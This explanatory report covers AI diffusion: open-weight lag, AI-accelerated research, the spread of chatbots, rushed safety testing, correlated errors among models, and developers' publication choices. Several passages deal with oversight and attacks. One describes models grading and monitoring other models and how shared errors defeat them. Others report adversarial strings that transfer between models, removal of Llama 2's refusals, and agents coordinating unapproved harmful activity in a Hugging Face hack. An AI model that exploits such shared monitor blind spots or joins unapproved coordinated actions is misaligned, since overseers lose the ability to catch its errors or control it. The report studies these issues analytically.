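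It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. Epoch AI's average has risen by a month, while AISI's estimate for hacking has fallen by two or three. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models catch up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. But three eras give only two halvings, and matching an era's first model is easier than matching the best current one. The lag has probably stayed at roughly three to seven months since 2023, with large swings around each release.

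### Could AI-assisted research widen the gap?

Leading laboratories now use their own models to do research, including models that nobody else has. If this speeds them up more than it speeds up their followers, the lag should grow.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores and its computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

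The factor of two is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

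Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra is employed at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

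rate of improvement ∝ √(research work × computing for experiments)

With the same amount of computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much research work. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

By the same formula, a follower that got as much research work out of AI as the leader, but had a quarter of the computing power for experiments, would find new methods half as fast. In practice its AI assistance will be worse too, because the models it can download are months older than those inside the leading laboratories. But a follower can also copy methods, which takes far fewer experiments than discovering them.

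It may take a while to see which effect is stronger. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a leader doubles its pace when a follower is four months behind. Each entry gives the lag in months and, in brackets, the gap in ability, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Follower keeps its old pace | Follower copies every advance four months later |
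|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (4) | 4 (4) |
| 4 | 4 (8) | 4 (8) |
| 12 | 8 (16) | 4 (8) |
| 24 | 14 (28) | 4 (8) |

For the first four months the two followers look the same, because both are still covering ground that the leader covered before it sped up. Their lag stays at four months during that time but the gap in ability doubles, so even a follower whose lag never grows ends up twice as far behind in ability.

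METR dates Anthropic's faster pace from October 2025, 14 months before Raschka's count in December 2026. If open-weight developers had kept to their old pace, they should have been about nine months behind by then, or nearly seven if the true speed-up is 1.4, but Raschka found a gap of three months. Either they have also sped up, by copying or by using AI in their own research, or much of Anthropic's gain is in models it has not released, or both. Public scores are not enough to tell which.

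Anthropic's internal records might show how far followers trail the leaders, but METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that some of its lead comes from methods its rivals have not yet worked out.

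## From one paid interface to products used by a billion people

Most organisations that use a language model use one that runs on another company's servers, and have never had a copy of one. OpenAI began selling this kind of access to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020, two weeks after it published the GPT-3 paper. Because companies sold access rather than copies, a billion people came to rely on models whose weights a few companies hold.

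### GPT-3 as a service

In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The income would help pay for research. Few companies could afford to run such a large model, so smaller companies would benefit more from a ready-made service. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused the model.

A customer wrote a program that sent a prompt to OpenAI over the internet. OpenAI ran the model on its servers, returned the continuation and charged for the tokens. Because GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the customer needed to know very little about machine learning. To build an advertising tool, for instance, a start-up could write a prompt containing several product descriptions, each followed by a good advert, and have its program add the user's description at the end. At the late 2022 price of $20 per million tokens,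 a 500-token request cost one cent.

OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to GPT-3, and their demonstrations spread on Twitter in July 2020. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* describes how Sharif Shameem, a web developer, got GPT-3 to write code for page layouts from requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon".

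Many of the examples were the best of several attempts. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, notes that the Guardian assembled an essay "by" the model from eight outputs. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that GPT-3 took about five attempts to produce a piece of fiction worth showing, compared with 100 for GPT-2. That success rate is far too low for a program that works unsupervised, but it can suit a writer who picks the best draft. Most of the early products Dale lists were writing aids of this kind, for emails, adverts and job descriptions. He thought GPT-3 was a poor fit for any task where the answer had to be true.

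OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that by March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and the service was generating 4.5 billion words a day. One customer, the search company Algolia, reduced the risk of false answers by using GPT-3 to find answers in a publisher's own archive. Algolia reported at least 91% precision in tests on 2.1 million news articles. These figures come from a promotional post, and the count of 300 does not show how many of the applications had paying users.

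Building on someone else's model also has risks. The provider can raise its price, reject the product or sell a similar one. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live. In September 2020, it announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Dale expected Microsoft's customers to get the benefits effectively for free, which would make it harder for a start-up to sell an email-writing tool.

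### AI21 Labs and Inspur copy the arrangement

AI21 Labs launched a similar service in August 2021 for its 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1-Jumbo. The company's *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* says that anyone could sign up and start immediately, and that customers could train a custom version on as few as 50 to 100 examples. AI21 Labs co-founder Ori Goshen says in CTech's *AI21 Labs looking to challenge OpenAI in language model race* that no company had previously offered open access without a waiting list. OpenAI removed its waiting list that November.

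OpenAI did not offer its interface in China, which left room for a local supplier. When the server maker Inspur unveiled its Yuan 1.0 model in October 2021, it told TechNode (2021) that it planned to open the model to developers through an interface and would need to control its use. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) tested such controls by applying to use four Chinese services. Inspur and the developers of GLM-130B asked applicants for their background and intended use. Baidu and the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had no such screening.

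Inspur had a large model and an interface but not a popular product. In February 2023 it said that Yuan 1.0 lagged behind ChatGPT and was not ready for mass deployment (TechNode, 2023). According to its developers' figures, Yuan 1.0 took about 12% more compute to train than GPT-3. ChatGPT's underlying model may have used more than either, but much of ChatGPT's lead over Yuan 1.0 probably came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

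### Why Google waited

In 2021, Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but let few outsiders use it. Its vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, said in November 2022 that it would be irresponsible to let people mass-produce text without controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer Cottier interviewed, said Google limited access mainly because of ethical concerns, and thought the managers were sincere.

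Google also had commercial reasons for caution. It earned most of its money from ads beside search results, and a search engine that gives wrong answers loses its users' trust. OpenAI had no search business to protect. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, cited the "reputational risk" of releasing a chatbot, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

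The novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing tool based on LaMDA and found it of little use, but he believed Google was being careful. Several of the writers in the trial found the tool's prose dull and full of clichés, which gave Google another reason to wait.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. OpenAI (2022) describes how it turned this model into a chatbot:

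1. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them.
2. Trainers ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot so that it produced answers to which the reward model gave high scores.

OpenAI had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed instructions. The new conversations improved the model's handling of users' mistakes. When asked about Columbus coming to America in 2015, InstructGPT described his excitement, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506.

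Users of the original GPT-3 needed an account meant for software developers, and often had to write a prompt that looked like the start of the text they wanted. With ChatGPT, anyone could type an ordinary question, then complain about the answer and get another. OpenAI called the release a "research preview", and its staff underestimated how much an easy, free interface would matter. They bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

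### The rivals respond

| Date | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announces the chatbot Bard, based on LaMDA, and opens it to selected testers |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft | Launches a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI model |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Releases Claude |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu | Presents Ernie Bot and opens it by invitation |
| 21 March 2023 | Google | Opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |
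| 11 April 2023 | Alibaba | Presents Tongyi Qianwen, the first of its Qwen models |
| 31 August 2023 | Baidu | Opens Ernie Bot to the general public in China |

ChatGPT led at least two companies to release the kind of model they had been holding back. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT appeared. It could respond quickly because it already had LaMDA, whereas DeepMind had needed seven months to match GPT-3 because it had to train a new model. Anthropic had trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. In March 2023 it said it was releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

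Microsoft did not need its own model. At the Bing launch, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today" (Michigan Public, 2023). Bing handled about 3% of search traffic and Google 93%, so Microsoft had little to lose if its chatbot made mistakes.

Google had much more to lose. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) promised wider access to Bard within weeks. An astronomer then noticed a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope in Bard's demonstration, and Google's market value fell by roughly 8%. Mollman (2023) reported that at a staff meeting in March, employees who had found the demonstration "demoralizing" questioned Pichai about the company's plans.

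### What running a model costs

In 2022, Cottier estimated the cost of using an already trained GPT-3-like model. The figures, which Rethink Priorities published, cover only computing costs, and 90% intervals are in brackets.

| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| 150 million English words from BLOOM on a rented server | $240 |
| The same number of words through OpenAI's interface | $4,000 |
| Text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year, from BLOOM | $160,000 (88,000–260,000) |
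| A programming assistant for a million developers for a year | $2 million (0.26–8.4 million) |
| Largest viable deployment | $2.6 million (1–6.2 million) |

Renting a server with eight A100s cost $240 a day, whether or not it was in use, at $10 an hour with a three-month commitment. The same $240 bought about 9 million words from OpenAI, so a company that needed fewer than that each day spent less by paying OpenAI, even before counting the wages of anyone hired to look after the server. Cottier guessed that about 5,000 people (100–45,000) had the skill to run BLOOM themselves.

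The "largest viable" deployment is the biggest one that someone could carry out and would find worth the money. Cottier estimated that it would cost 20% as much as developing the model (10–68%), and concluded that anyone hoping to limit diffusion should concentrate on development.

OpenAI's traffic suggests that the estimate was too low. In March 2021 OpenAI was generating 4.5 billion words a day, 30 times as many as one BLOOM server could produce. At Cottier's price, this would cost $7,200 a day, or $2.6 million a year. OpenAI had therefore reached Cottier's estimated maximum about 21 months before the study came out, if most of the words came from the full-size model, and its traffic was still growing.

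A comparison of operations shows how quickly use can overtake training. Running a model takes only the prediction step of the 6ND rule, which is 2 of the 6 operations. If T is the number of tokens the model processes for its users, the totals for running and training are equal when

2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its break-even point is 900 billion. OpenAI would have reached that in five months at 4.5 billion words, or about 6 billion tokens, a day. DeepSeek's V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its break-even point is 44 trillion. The hosting company Fireworks was processing 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, though across many models. Some of those tokens were repeated input, which a host can store partly processed and charge less for.

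In February 2023, Cottier corrected the estimate and wrote that the most successful language models take much more computing to run than to develop. The evidence included the companies' own reports that running models took 70% of Facebook's power capacity for AI and about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning. Both companies were then running many systems other than chatbots.

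Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models. That balance may well have shifted since, because OpenAI now has about four times as many weekly users, and models that reason at length use many more tokens per answer.

Cottier kept the conclusion about development for a different reason, which has held up better. A developer must pay for a training run before it has anything to sell, while a company that runs a model can rent one server and add more as customers pay. Development is therefore still the harder barrier for a newcomer that wants its own model. Anyone who uses published weights avoids that barrier and pays only to run the model. But serving hundreds of millions of people takes so many chips that running the model has become a serious barrier too.

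### A billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, reports 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. PPC Land reports that Google's Gemini app, the successor to Bard, passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier.

The two totals are not directly comparable because Google's counts monthly users and OpenAI's counts weekly users. Someone who opens an app once a month would count towards a monthly figure but be missing from a weekly one three weeks out of four. Many people also use both companies' products, so adding the totals would count them twice.

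Estimates of business use vary far more. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. In August 2025, just under 10% of firms in a broad US Census Bureau sample said they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. McKinsey counts a whole company as using AI if one department does, and the Census sample includes many small firms, such as restaurants and builders. Both surveys also cover AI other than language models, and both are more than a year old.

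### Did the race shorten safety checks?

Competition changed what companies were willing to release. In December 2022 Google's leaders thought a chatbot too unreliable to launch, but less than eight weeks later they announced one, Bard, without having made it reliable. When Pichai was asked about Bard's false answers in April 2023, he said that nobody in the field had solved the problem (Murray, 2023). Google had added a button for checking the answers with an ordinary search. That same month, Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard before its launch had pleaded with the company not to release it. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

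Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted some users and declared its love for a New York Times reporter. Ten days after launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company said that very long conversations confused the model and that it could not have perfected the product in a laboratory alone. Laboratory testing can miss rare faults, but long conversations are an obvious thing to test.

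The case of ChatGPT is less clear. According to the account Willison quotes, some safety staff did not know it had launched. This shows poor communication, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped any tests. The company had used human feedback to reduce harmful answers and added a filter for unsafe content, and it listed the model's remaining faults in the announcement.

OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

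The six months reported for GPT-4 included work to improve the model's behaviour, while the week reported for GPT-4o covered only one set of tests on a finished model, so the two periods aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o was also closer to its predecessor than GPT-4 had been to GPT-3.5, so testers had less new to examine. But even with automated tests, testers need time to find problems that nobody has written a test for, and developers need time to fix what the testers find. The employees' complaints are fairly good evidence that launch dates sometimes limited testing, although outsiders can't tell whether longer testing would have changed any decision to release.

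AI companies have sometimes held back a product despite competition. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for more safety tests, even though Chinese developers were already giving strong models away. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, when it could have sold it to everyone. Both companies made these exceptions for products with an unusually clear danger. OpenAI could never take back the weights once it released them, and Anthropic's model could build complete cyberattacks.

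## How alike the models are and which failures they share

More than a billion people now get answers from a handful of models, so it matters whether those models make the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farming, where one disease can ruin every field of the same crop. They showed that monoculture can do damage even without such a shock. An algorithm may judge job applicants better than any single employer does, yet employers as a group can make worse decisions when they all use it, partly because no one independently reassesses the applicants it underrates.

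### Copies, relatives and strangers

Sometimes many products run on the same model, as the early GPT-3 applications did, and its faults can show up in any of them. Running more copies of the model gives little protection against those faults. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 experiment, ten agents running on one model bet on the answers to 50 questions. They tended to be wrong on the same questions, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market got 67.6% of the questions right, while one agent working alone got 70.2%.

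Similar agents can also misbehave together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few agents refused.

Other models are related because their developers started from the same published weights or distilled the same teacher model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares a Llama model that handles images with the text-only Llama it probably came from. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

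Models trained from scratch by separate companies can also behave alike, because their developers use much of the same web text, the same basic design and similar human feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This is weaker evidence of shared failures than it looks, because forecasters' errors can correlate even when none of them has made a mistake. If three forecasters all correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 70 points in the same direction.

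### Counting shared mistakes

Multiple-choice tests give a cleaner measure. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and one gets 30 wrong and the other 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 30% × 20% of the questions, or 6. With three wrong options to choose from, they would pick the same wrong answer on 2 of those 6. The last column shows an invented result for two models that fail alike.

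| | Expected by chance | Models that fail alike |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 6 | 12 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 2 | 8 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 67% |

Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

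Some models from different companies may be related. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models are more alike. They sorted 130 models into five groups by test score and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy alone. The remaining similarity was greatest among the highest-scoring models.

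Models can also fail together simply because some questions are hard. If half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, two models might both get every easy question right and each get half the hard ones wrong, independently of each other. Each model is then wrong on 25% of the test, and multiplying their error rates gives an expected overlap of about 6%. The actual overlap is 12.5%, even though the models share no flaw.

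Jo, Garg and Raghavan (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026) tested that explanation on data from the same two leaderboards. Garg had worked on the 2025 study and Raghavan on the 2021 one. They used the models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Accounting for both removed most of the excess agreement on HELM, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, clusters of agreement remained, and these seemed to match who had built the models.

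This correction can hide real similarities between models, because a blind spot that every model shares looks the same as a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but looked alike when the sample included other companies' models.

The models clearly share many mistakes, but nobody has settled how many come from similar training. The cause doesn't change the harm to users, but it matters when choosing a remedy. A differently trained model may avoid mistakes that come from similar training, though it won't help much with questions that are too hard for all the models.

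### People whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what shared mistakes do to individuals. Their measure is a ratio:

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, we would expect all three to wrongly refuse the same applicant in 0.1% of cases. If the actual figure is 1%, then H, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate, is 10.

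In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues used US census data to train simple models that predicted people's employment, income and health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same survey. Error rates were nearly identical either way, but models with shared training data were generally wrong about the same people more often. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it.

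Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. In a test on photographs, models that started from CLIP, a shared image model, had less similar failures than models trained from scratch on a single small dataset. The researchers suspected that CLIP's broader training had kept the models from learning the small dataset's quirks.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same model, 75% would get none, because the same quarter of applicants would get every interview.

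Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. A further simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person, also showed a benefit when all employers used the same model. The applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the favourites had several offers to choose from. Employers did worst with a single model and best with the newest models from different companies, which were fairly alike but accurate enough to make up for it.

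### Oaks and rivers

Models can converge on the same few ideas even when a request has no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They turned the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advert with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

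Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers have similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it, since Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

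In a test by Schaeffer and colleagues, language models compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models may only be copying human habits. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of their crowd workers had used a language model.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problems of embeddings by asking models for single words. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which records of people's answers already existed.

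Giving the same answer is harmless when that answer is "oak", but it matters more when thousands of people ask for a business idea or an essay topic. Better prompts help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for unusual metaphors cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not reliably increase the number of distinct ideas.

### One model checking another

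Developers use language models to grade answers, filter training data and monitor other models, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the models accept 10% and 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. If the correlation is 0.3, the share is about 2.5%, five times as high. It can reach at most 5%, which happens when the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts and so adds no protection.

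Choosing a checker from another company may do little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

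Models that grade other models' answers can also be biased towards models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 grade written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama did better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen's 41%.

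Larger panels run into the same problem. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes nine of them worth only 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.391). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

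| Test | Panel | Panel's score compared with its best member |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence logic (MNLI) | 9 judges | 0.2 points higher |
| Sentence logic (SNLI) | 9 judges | 6.5 points lower |
| Plausible explanations (AlphaNLI) | 9 judges | 2.5 points lower |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 6.2 points lower |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because nobody knows which member is best until after the test. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no system that picks one of the models' answers can get a question right if every model gets it wrong. Among 67 models from 21 providers, every model was wrong on the same 5.2% of open-ended mathematics questions. A statistical model that allowed for correlation between the language models had predicted 2.3%.

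Checking works better when developers choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou measured how well different models' answers to ordinary prompts compress together, since similarly structured texts compress well. They used this measure to pick varied groups of five from 38 models. Under majority vote, those groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a second model helped most when its errors overlapped least with the first's, and that choosing a model from a different family didn't guarantee a small overlap. This result is tentative because the paper tested only two judges.

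Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check misses wrong answers that don't contradict each other, and a well-trained model is more likely to fail in this way.

### Flaws and research findings that carry over

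An attack on one model may work on others. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched for strings of odd text that made Vicuna, an open-weight model, obey harmful requests. They tried the same strings on models whose weights they did not have. The strings worked most of the time on GPT-3.5 and about two-thirds of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations, which may help explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable.

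Similarities between models could also help safety researchers, who can examine open-weight models in ways that closed ones don't allow. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can translate one model's embeddings into another's, and that activity at similar depths is consistent across several networks. A method for finding dangerous behaviour inside an open model might therefore work on a closed one.

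The evidence for that is indirect, and findings can fail to carry over to new datasets even when the models stay the same. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to spot false claims that two models both accepted. It scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On new datasets it scored 0.64 to 0.66, losing at least half its advantage over guessing. A safety team would have to retest such a method on each model it wants to protect.

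### What still sets models apart

Training after pretraining can make models more or less alike. In the three training pipelines Parikh could examine stage by stage, fine-tuning on example answers moved models furthest towards the common words. The leading companies' heavily trained assistants gave the most conventional answers. Measured against all the other models' answers, those from models tuned to play characters were, on average, about half as likely as those from leading American companies' models. Some assistants also have stable preferences of their own. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as its cheese all eight times. However, much of the variety in the most unusual models' answers came from random sampling, and it shrank when Parikh made the models give their most likely answer.

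Bommasani and colleagues also found that systems built from a shared model failed the same people or groups less consistently when they retrained all of the model's weights for each task than when they kept the weights fixed and trained only a small final layer.

Safeguards can differ even between near-copies. Palisade Research removed most of Llama 2's refusals. The modified model would probably make many of the same mistakes as the original on an exam while answering dangerous requests that the original refused. Correlated errors on ordinary tests are therefore weak evidence that two models have the same safeguards.

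Developers' policies create further differences. GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos may be similarly good at hacking, but anyone can download the first, while Anthropic controls who uses the second.

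## What a developer can still control: publication, access and lead time

In 2026 Anthropic and Zhipu each had a model that could build serious cyberattacks. Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's servers, and five months later Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's caution did not stop Zhipu, but it gave some companies time to repair their software before GLM-5.3's release. Although a developer can rarely prevent followers from building a similar model, it can affect how soon they do so and who gets to use such a model in the meantime.

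### What each choice holds back

| Choice | What others get | What they still lack | How long it held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce only the result | Proof that it can be done | Method, data, weights | About 4 months from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1 |
| Publish the method too | Design and settings | Computing, engineers, weights | 7 months for DeepMind and 23 for Meta after the GPT-3 paper |
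| Delay the paper | Nothing yet | Everything | 4 months for GPT-3, 9 for Gopher |
| Sell access through an interface | The model's outputs | Weights | Until they build or distil an equivalent |
| Share with chosen partners | Nothing, unless a partner leaks | Everything | 1 week for LLaMA's weights, 5 months for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview |
| Release the weights | A model to run and alter | The means to make the next one | No time at all |

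These periods depended on who was trying to catch up and what else they could find. OpenAI hid o1's training method and its full reasoning, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later, possibly with some help from the outputs of OpenAI's models.

The two delays are Cottier's estimates for Rethink Priorities. He counted each delay from the date the paper could have been ready if the team had written it up immediately. Both developers apparently waited partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays slowed diffusion significantly, but did not estimate by how much. GPT-3's delay was shorter but probably mattered more, because it held back the news that scaling worked so well. GPT-3 was already widely known while DeepMind was withholding Gopher.

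A delay also stops working once somebody else gets the same result, and OpenAI could not have known how soon that would happen.

Cottier ranks what developers publish by its potential for harm, with algorithmic insights first, then training data, trained models, software tools and training code. Insights come first because they help the strongest rivals most. This ranking is based on the assumption that the main danger is faster progress towards much more powerful AI. For someone worried about criminals using today's models, trained models should come first, because a criminal can do little with an algorithmic insight such as a better scaling law.

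### Have the leaders published less?

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would become more closed about their language models than they had been over the previous three years. He expected that as models became more valuable, the wish to protect a lead would outweigh the prestige of publishing. At that time even secretive developers described their methods, and all nine projects in his case studies had published the model's design and training settings.

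OpenAI broke with that practice in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Google's first Gemini report, that December, gave parameter counts only for the two smallest versions. But OpenAI disclosed that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. This showed rivals that scaling still improved models predictably, which is the kind of insight Cottier most wanted developers to keep quiet.

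The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from changes in the questions and in the companies covered, so the direction is more reliable than the size. Anthropic cut material from METR's 2026 assessment to avoid helping other developers, which also fits the forecast.

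DeepSeek, by contrast, published its methods. Its V3 paper explains how the company trained the model with 8-bit numbers to save computing and memory, and how it divided the work among 2,048 chips. The R1 paper describes the reinforcement learning that produced the model's reasoning. Cottier's forecast still looks right, because DeepSeek was not one of the three companies it covered. But the leading companies can keep a method secret only until a capable follower works it out and publishes it, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models.

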